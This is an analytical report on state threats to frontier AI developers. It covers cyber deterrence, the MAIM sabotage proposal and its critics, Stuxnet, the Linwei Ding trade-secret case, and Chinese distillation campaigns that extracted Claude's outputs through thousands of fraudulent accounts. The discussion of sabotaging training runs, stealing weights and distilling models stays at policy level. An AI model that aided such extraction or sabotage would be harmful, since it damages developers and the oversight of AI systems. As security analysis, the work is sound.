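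The United States proposed a norm that, in peacetime, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public. A United Nations group of governmental experts included a similar norm in a 2015 report, which the leaders of the G20 countries later endorsed. The norm is voluntary and does not forbid copying model weights. Whether it would protect a developer from sabotage depends on what counts as critical infrastructure. A running service that hospitals depend on is much more likely to count than a model still in training.

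International law leaves a similar gap because states have not agreed on what counts as force in cyberspace. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force and allows self-defence against an armed attack, which is a higher threshold. According to Nye, a cyber operation would be an armed attack only if it destroyed property or injured or killed people.

By that test, setting fire to a data centre could qualify, but stealing weights would not. Corrupting a training run is harder to classify because it could waste hundreds of millions of dollars without breaking a machine, and lawyers would have to decide whether a ruined model is destroyed property. In wartime, the laws of armed conflict require attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid disproportionate harm. Both judgements would be difficult if the developer served an army as well as millions of private customers.

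The United States has long objected to spying for commercial advantage while accepting spying for national security, a distinction that China's president endorsed in a 2015 pledge. AI developers' secrets are valuable for both purposes. A government that stole a training technique could say it did so for defence, even if its companies also profited.

Norms restrain a state only if others can identify it as the offender and it cares about their opinion. Nye judged in 2017 that cyber norms were still at an early stage. A government that already has a terrible reputation, or believes its survival is at stake, may give norms little weight.

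Tolerance for spying also has a limit. A government that finds an implant can seldom tell what it is for, so in a crisis it might treat ordinary espionage as preparation for an attack. This gives a cautious state a reason to stop spying just when it most wants information.

### Objections to cyber deterrence

Some critics doubt that deterrence works in cyberspace at all. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, whom Nye quotes, write that of all the concepts in nuclear strategy, deterrence is probably the "least transferable to cyber war". They add that a country as dependent on networks as the United States would suffer badly in an exchange of cyberattacks. Nye answers that retaliation need not take place online. He also considers nuclear deterrence the wrong comparison because it aims to prevent every attack. Deterrence can be useful even if it prevents only some attacks, just as laws against burglary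 are useful even though burglaries continue.

The large number of cyber operations is harder to reconcile with effective deterrence. Nye cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that deterrence works where states need it most and usually fails everywhere else. For an AI company, threats may therefore prevent an openly destructive attack but do little to stop theft. This is a serious weakness because theft is also more likely to succeed.

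The United States has tried to make up for such failures through "persistent engagement", or continually disrupting opponents' operations. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye describes this as a way to reinforce deterrence by making attacks harder to carry out. Maschmeyer warns that it could instead lead opponents to take more risks, such as seeking larger effects with less control.

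Maschmeyer thinks the difficulty of cyber operations, more than tacit rules between states, explains why cyber conflict has stayed so limited. Nye accepts that it is always hard to show that deterrence caused a particular act of restraint.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts of the threat to an AI company. If a state holds back because it fears punishment, the danger rises sharply when a war starts or the sanctions run out. If it holds back because sabotage is difficult, the danger rises when it acquires better tools or learns more about the company's systems.

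Past wars give some support to the second explanation. Maschmeyer found that cyber operations played no part in Russia's seizure of Crimea, although the fighting should have made Russia less concerned about further punishment. Former officials cited by Nye say the United States may have refrained from cyberattacks on air defences in Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011 because of the laws of war and doubts about its ability to confirm the damage. But none of these wars was between two major cyber powers, and no side had a frontier AI developer to attack.

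## Judging the argument for preventive sabotage

A government is most likely to accept the consequences of launching an attack if it thinks its survival is at stake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case that AI will put governments in that position. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to give its owner lasting dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage will discourage states from starting such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first.

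### The argument and its premises

MAIM rests on four premises:

1. A decisive lead in AI would threaten the survival of every rival.
2. Rivals can see a bid for such a lead coming.
3. They can sabotage it at a cost they are willing to pay.
4. Because each state knows this, none makes the bid.

The threat to survival comes from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use the AI peacefully. They would also be in danger if the developer lost control of the AI.

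Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one.

MAD threatens punishment after a nuclear attack, while MAIM threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore reject objections that attacks are hard to attribute or retaliate for. They argue that the threat can work as long as the developer's government expects someone to wreck the project.

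Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it isn't always clear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A commenter on their article took MAIM to be both a forecast, based on states already having the means and motive to cripple each other's AI projects, and a recommendation that they keep those projects vulnerable. A threat assessment needs only the forecast. Sabotage could still happen if MAIM failed as a deterrent, because a government whose threats had been ignored would have to decide whether to carry them out.

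### From espionage to physical attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation. It starts with espionage to learn what a rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which an insider or hacker degrades a model's training so that the model turns out mediocre. If that achieves too little, the state can openly disable data centres or their power supply through a cyberattack. Above that come physical attacks on data centres, which they consider probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder and includes destroying chip supply chains near the top.

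A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing model weights is arguably sabotage too, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft gives a frightened state an option that is easier than corrupting a training run and less provocative than causing an outage. But the state would need enough chips to use the stolen model, and might have to keep stealing newer models.

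Hendrycks and Khoja want each step up the ladder to signal growing alarm. Covert sabotage is a poor signal, because engineers who blame a software bug for a poor model won't know that a rival is warning them. A government that wants to deter its rival has to reveal that it can interfere, but it may then lose the access it needs to interfere again.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. When they wrote, they thought China was about six months behind the United States and AI was improving slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If one country pulled ahead, the other might steal its model. They also think a nuclear power could protect enough of its weapons to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a similar argument by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks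 even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of a few months could become enormous once one side automates its research. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. At that rate, a country that automated its research six months before its rival would do five years' worth of work in those six months.

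That figure assumes that everything speeds up. If half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, and that wait doesn't get shorter, speeding up the rest tenfold makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. Six months then yield about 11 months' worth of work. A five-year lead might well frighten a rival into drastic action, but countries already live with gaps close to 11 months.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. Even a brilliant weapon design would still have to be tested and manufactured. But he accepts that leaders who expected a sudden and complete advantage might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

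### Whether rivals would see it coming

Frontier AI needs data centres that are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that these facilities cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a developer can't easily put them underground. But a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. A foreign government would probably need a source inside the company or access to its systems to find out.

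*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that MAIM understates how hard it would be for states to follow a rival's progress. Sudden advances could surprise them. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might spread training over many sites or conceal it, and that a foreign government could misjudge a model's military value even if the project was public.

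Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame this on the race for superintelligence rather than on MAIM. This is a fair defence of their policy, since states would spy on each other and misread the results even without MAIM. But it gives little support to the forecast that states will sabotage the right project at the right time, because a government with poor information might miss the dangerous project or attack one that was years from success.

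David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. The five cyber operations against Ukraine that Maschmeyer studied took between 3 and 31 months, so even several months may be too short to prepare one from scratch. A government that took MAIM seriously would therefore have to gain access to a developer's systems long before it had evidence of any danger.

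### Where the red line would be

Nuclear deterrence benefits from an obvious red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress has no equivalent event. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because when a rival advances in small steps, no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, where AI systems design their successors, and say that a huge number of systems doing this without human help would clearly justify disruption. They also argue that threats can work without exact thresholds. For example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

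The power grid is an imperfect comparison because a national blackout would be easy to recognise, and a state gives up very little by not causing one. Automation of research increases gradually. A company could let AI do nine-tenths of its research while its staff still approved the main decisions. Its government could then truthfully deny that the research was fully autonomous, and the rival state would have to either attack over the remaining tenth or not carry out its threat. Talks between governments could make the line clearer, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but only if each side let the other check what its companies were doing.

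### How much time sabotage would buy

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI developers easy targets at present. They describe most developers' security as lax and think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But such a blockade would hurt a developer's expansion more than its current work, because the chips it already owns would keep running.

Wildeford and Delaney are less convinced that sabotage would work. A company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and a disabled building doesn't erase copies of the model stored at other sites. The attacker would also have to deal with the rival country's other developers. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, rejects MAIM partly for this reason. In Mazarr's later summary of the objection, neither the United States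 nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

The point about the number of targets applies mainly to physical attacks meant to cripple a country's whole AI industry. A state that feared one exceptionally advanced project would have fewer targets, but would first have to identify that project.

### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage. It is also the best available test of how long such sabotage can delay a program, because international inspectors counted the centrifuges and measured the enriched uranium at the Iranian plant throughout the operation.

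Estimates of Stuxnet's effect vary widely. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, suggested in December 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government thought this too high, because enrichment had recovered. In the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage inconclusive and argued that Stuxnet might have benefited Iran on balance.

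The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An analyst can estimate the number of broken centrifuges, the lost uranium production or the delay to a possible bomb. Estimating the delay requires a guess about how fast Iran would have expanded its programme without the sabotage. The two-year figure came from the US government, which, according to Sanger, had run the operation with Israel. American officials knew more than outside analysts, but they had an interest in believing that the operation had worked.

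Even a two-year delay to Iran's nuclear program would be a modest result for an operation that took about five years to develop. A delay that long might still be enough in AI, where a rival could catch up in much less time, but it would be hard to cause. If an attacker disabled a tenth of a developer's chips, a training run planned for six months would take 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.7 months, roughly three weeks longer. Secretly corrupting the model could waste the whole run, but engineers who discovered the problem could return to an earlier copy, whereas Iran had to build new centrifuges.

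Sabotage might have to be repeated to stop a project from recovering, and the Iranian case suggests that this can lead to military strikes. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists two other precedents, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme. Germany was already at war with the Allies, North Korea obtained nuclear weapons anyway, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. None of these cases shows what would happen if a state sabotaged a nuclear-armed great power in peacetime.

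### Whether the threat would deter

Rehman and his RAND colleagues argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might not stop a determined rival. A government that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage gives the programme up for certain, while one that carries on loses it only if the attack succeeds, so the government may as well carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research, and that the rival's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also point out that MAIM doesn't require a country to abandon AI, only its riskiest methods.

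This last reply is the most persuasive. A company could keep people in charge of its research and still build very capable models, so its government would give up much less by complying than Rehman and colleagues assume. But the bargain fails if the government believes full automation is the only way to win.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM can deter only those who already believe in it, because a government that has never considered preventive sabotage won't hold back to avoid it. The paper also predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will change what a dangerous project requires, but it acknowledges that even temporary deterrence could allow more time to make AI safer.

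Mazarr identifies another way the threat could backfire. If superintelligence would let a country block any attack, the threat would give that country a reason to hurry and to hide its progress until it was safe from attack.

### Whether an attack would start a war

Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection is that the victim could deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might fear American dominance and still prefer that risk to nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to preventive war: China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Nuclear weapons are likely to restrain both governments for longer than disbelief,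 since leaders could come to take superintelligence seriously.

Most people today regard training a model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change. They consider a bid for total dominance to be aggression, and sabotaging it to be self-defence. But the attacked government would decide how to respond, and it would probably describe its own project as defensive too.

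Rehman and colleagues worry most about misjudgement. If each side is ready to attack but neither can tell when the other has become dangerous, the result could be what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) gives the idea that superintelligence would create openings for a disarming strike as an example of hype about military AI. Such hype can still be dangerous if it convinces a government that time is running out.

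Critics of MAIM would rather make AI companies harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. This would reduce what an attacker could gain, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals might see these protections as preparation for a bid for dominance. A state that feared a heavily protected project might then attack before the protections were complete.

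### What the formal models add

A few researchers have tried to predict mathematically what states would do in an AI race, but most of their models leave out sabotage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, models two states that choose only whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how large the downsides of racing must be before a pause serves their interests. The size of the gap between the states matters because a leader can pause without falling behind, whereas a state that is behind is tempted to take fewer precautions.

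*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include sabotage. Its model starts with the United States and China playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as loss of control over AI.

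The result for repeated rounds is surprising because the prospect of future punishment helps players cooperate in many versions of the game. The sabotage result follows from how a prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes. If a country expects sabotage to fail or start a war, it may do better by leaving its rival alone, in which case the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a misleading title for this purpose, because pre-emption there means deploying AGI before a rival does. The paper concludes that states will race despite the danger, since a state that holds back can lose everything whether the leader controls its AI or not. For comparison, though, it also calculates when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile:

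**Required gain = (cost of trying + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success**

Suppose a state loses 5 units by trying and another 100 from retaliation if the attempt fails. At a 90% chance of success, the gain from success has to exceed (5 + 0.1 × 100) ÷ 0.9, or about 17 units, for the attempt to be worthwhile. At 50% it has to exceed 110, and at 10%, 950.

To apply to sabotage, the formula has to use the chance of retaliation instead of the chance of failure. A successful nuclear first strike destroys the weapons the victim would have used to retaliate, but successful sabotage of an AI company leaves the victim's armed forces intact. If sabotage has a 90% chance of working and a 50% chance of provoking retaliation, the gain has to exceed (5 + 0.5 × 100) ÷ 0.9, or about 61 units, more than three times the figure for the first strike. The numbers are illustrative,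 but the comparison suggests that better hacking alone won't make preventive sabotage attractive if the victim is likely to retaliate anyway.

### What a state would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask which variables create pressure for a preventive attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) focuses on beliefs, arguing that an adversary would attack only if it thought that AI can give a country a decisive advantage and that the United States is on track to get one, and if it feared what the United States would do with that advantage. Credible American restraint might therefore be enough to prevent a war.

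Together with the objections to MAIM, this suggests that for open preventive sabotage to seem worth the risk, a government would have to believe five things:

1. A rival will soon gain a decisive advantage from AI.
2. The rival would use that advantage against it, or would lose control of the AI.
3. It cannot protect itself by catching up, stealing the model or relying on its nuclear weapons.
4. Sabotage would delay every project that matters, for long enough to change the outcome.
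5. The likely retaliation would be less bad than doing nothing.

A government that was 70% sure of each of the five beliefs, assuming the ones before it were true, would be only about 17% sure of all five. At 90% each, the figure is 59%. A government may still attack over a small chance of subjugation if attacking seems to carry little risk. Attacking a nuclear power is very risky, however, because retaliation could also threaten the government's survival.

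Covert sabotage requires less confidence about retaliation if the government expects to remain unidentified. Espionage requires hardly any of these beliefs, because a state that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough already has a reason to find out. For pre-positioning, a state need only believe that sabotage might one day be necessary.

If a government thinks its rival will soon be able to block any attack, it can't wait until it is sure that sabotage is justified, and it may attack on evidence that it would normally consider too weak.

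## Assessing China

In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, publicly set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites the 2025 threat assessment by American intelligence agencies, which concluded that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

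China's main obstacle in AI is a shortage of chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in the United States and 14% in China. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to Chinese buyers. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping acknowledged gaps in basic theory and key technologies and told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. Even so, Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023.

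The chip shortage makes some of a developer's assets more useful to China than others. Stolen weights would give China a model it might not have had the chips to train. Designs for chips and data centres, and techniques that get more out of each chip, would ease the shortage.

The Chinese military also wants AI. According to Just Security, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, has documented dozens of army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But the contracts also show that the army can buy much of what it needs from a Chinese company. A stolen American model would be most useful for tasks that Chinese models do less well, perhaps finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.

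China probably also wants to know how far American AI laboratories have progressed. This is a fairly safe inference. American agencies have tested Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese networks, and AI companies have told the US government about unpublished discoveries in cryptography. A few of these companies' internal documents would be very useful to a Chinese official deciding how urgently to replace the country's encryption.

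### Distillation as a substitute

Chinese companies already distill American models, which gives them part of what they would gain by stealing the models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three companies that generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 such accounts. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba, the company that develops the Qwen models.

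| Company | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
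| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million, May to July | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability a company obtained. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the February total, but a small set of well-chosen reasoning examples could be more useful than millions of routine answers. The two reports also cover different companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detection, so the jump from 16 million to 151 million doesn't measure growth. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba-linked operators between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the 151 million figure, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

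Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It hasn't released the underlying data. It also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, so Anthropic is unlikely to be badly wrong about the general pattern.

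On 8 September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

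The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The models' release dates only partly support this. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. Both came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates. Older models on the list, such as variants of GPT-4, could have helped train the version that the $5.6 million refers to.

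### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* warns readers against overstating the claim.

Awareness is also a very easy standard to meet. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies in February, so by September a Chinese official could have learned about the campaigns from the news. The government then defended the companies, which is more informative.

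American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce gave Beijing's first direct response in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

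After the September advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial issue (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026). An article from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes an earlier White House memorandum on distillation as part of a new round of technology controls.

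China is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic says so too. The dispute is about the fraudulent accounts and the scale. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the Trump administration treats small or authorised distillation as normal, and industrial-scale distillation through false accounts as theft. Saying that everyone distils doesn't answer the charge of fraud. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not address any of the claims about particular models, and that distillation isn't obviously illegal.

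The public evidence is strong enough to conclude that the Chinese government tolerates distillation, but not that Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were a state operation. The government could still benefit from them, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to support state intelligence work. An agency could therefore ask for a model that Alibaba had improved with Claude's answers.

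### Whether distillation makes theft less attractive

If Chinese companies can get close to an American model by distilling it, the state gains less from stealing the weights. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, warned that the distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap" between the two countries' companies, according to MeriTalk.

Distillation reduces what China would gain by stealing a model, but by a smaller proportion if the model is stolen before its release. Suppose Chinese models would trail by seven months without distillation and four months with it, and a stolen model takes a month to install. Stealing a model on the day of its release would then gain China six months without distillation and three with it, a reduction of half. Stealing it three months before release would gain nine months without distillation and six with it, a reduction of a third. These figures are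 illustrative, because nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation has shortened the lag.

A company can distil only a model it can query. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. Distillation also can't reveal the developer's unpublished research or its customers' data. It therefore gives China less reason to steal the weights of a released model, but China keeps most of its motive to spy on what the developer keeps private.

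The campaigns also show how much Chinese companies value American models. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. But this demand is commercial, and a company that wants cheap training data for a coding assistant may have different goals from an intelligence service that wants to break into foreign networks. The campaigns would be stronger evidence of the state's motive if the companies had concentrated on finding software flaws or on another intelligence task.

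Distillation also poses a security risk for China. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude, and that some contained sensitive information from state-affiliated organisations. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure, which gave Anthropic a view of that work. For this reason, a Chinese security official might well prefer a stolen model that runs on Chinese computers.

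Better American defences could also make theft more attractive. The three agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. If this works, Chinese companies will get less from distillation, and some may look for insiders or help from the state instead. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would frighten China's laboratories. If that is right, the laboratories have little reason to change their methods.

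### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies involved an employee who copied files. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. At trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of this material.

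Ding took part in investor meetings for one Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and in 2023 founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". Knowing how to make thousands of chips work together would be valuable to a country short of them. Distillation can't supply that knowledge, because a model's answers don't reveal how Google wires its data centres.

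In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

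The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Later in 2023, Ding applied to a government-backed programme that funds technology specialists. Such programmes can reward people who bring foreign secrets to China even if no official asked them to steal anything. But Ding's application isn't evidence that the government recruited him, and he applied after copying the files.

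An intelligence analyst can reach a judgement on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs. But the public record of the case is much stronger evidence that Chinese start-ups are a market for stolen AI secrets than that Chinese intelligence ran the theft.

Two other incidents often come up. Google said in 2010 that the Operation Aurora intrusion had originated in China and that the hackers had tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. Aurora is a much better precedent for state espionage than the Ding case, but it happened long before Google developed today's models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed details of its AI designs. The *New York Times*, which revealed the breach in 2024, reported that OpenAI's executives believed the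 hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government, so the breach should not count as evidence against China.

### Intrusions into technology companies and government agencies

In June 2026 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that China-linked hackers were behind more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) adds that five of the China-linked groups targeted technology companies more than any other sector. CrowdStrike thinks they wanted technology, intellectual property and access to the companies' customers.

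The count is good evidence that China-linked groups often break into technology companies. It doesn't measure how often they target AI developers, because the technology sector also includes software vendors and cloud providers. eWeek's account names no AI developer as a victim. An analyst would need to know how many intrusions there were, how many affected AI developers, and what the hackers took.

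The percentage also includes only intrusions that someone detected and that CrowdStrike attributed to a state. If one country's hackers are better at staying hidden, their share will look too small. CrowdStrike, an American company, may also know less about American or allied operations than about Chinese ones. Its statement that AI capabilities are probably attractive targets is an interpretation of the hackers' motives.

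On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called ARTEX to break into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the CIA system was unclassified and investigators hadn't established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

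The hackers' use of ARTEX is weak evidence of their identity because anyone can get its code. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed control panels for it by early November. Microsoft has linked a China-aligned group to other attacks with the tool, but that doesn't prove the same group broke into the American agencies. The Chinese embassy rejected the allegation as an attempt to smear China. In a fuller statement, published in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, the embassy said China opposes hacking and wants new international rules.

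If the suspicion is correct, China was willing to spy on well-defended American targets while the two governments were holding talks. But the breaches don't show an interest in AI companies, and they may even suggest that Chinese hackers can do a lot without a stolen frontier model, since a freely available tool was apparently good enough.

### The 2015 pledge

In September 2015, Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The Obama administration had been preparing sanctions as Xi's state visit approached.

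The pledge may have had some effect for a while. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful intrusions by China-based groups. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese military officers in May 2014. It also suggested that the remaining hackers had become more selective, so fewer intrusions didn't necessarily mean much less espionage.

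By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The following month the United States charged two men with hacking technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then American officials had stopped treating the agreement as an effective restraint, and relations had worsened with the trade war.

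Even if China kept the pledge perfectly, American AI developers would be exposed to theft. The pledge doesn't cover theft for military purposes, and because it bans only "knowingly" supporting commercial theft, a government could be aware of what its companies are doing and still comply if it didn't help them. Still, the history suggests that Beijing will adjust its behaviour when sanctions look likely and it wants a summit to go well.

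### What China could lose now

China could lose access to American chips if it were caught stealing a frontier model. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. A theft clearly attributed to China would be a strong argument for blocking those exports again, which would leave China with fewer of the chips it needs to run the stolen model.

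The United States also has reasons to hold back. Just Security warns that sanctions on China's leading AI companies could lead Beijing to restrict exports of critical minerals, and that the United States can't separate heavy rare earths in meaningful quantities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the White House made its April accusations weeks before Trump was due to seek economic concessions in Beijing.

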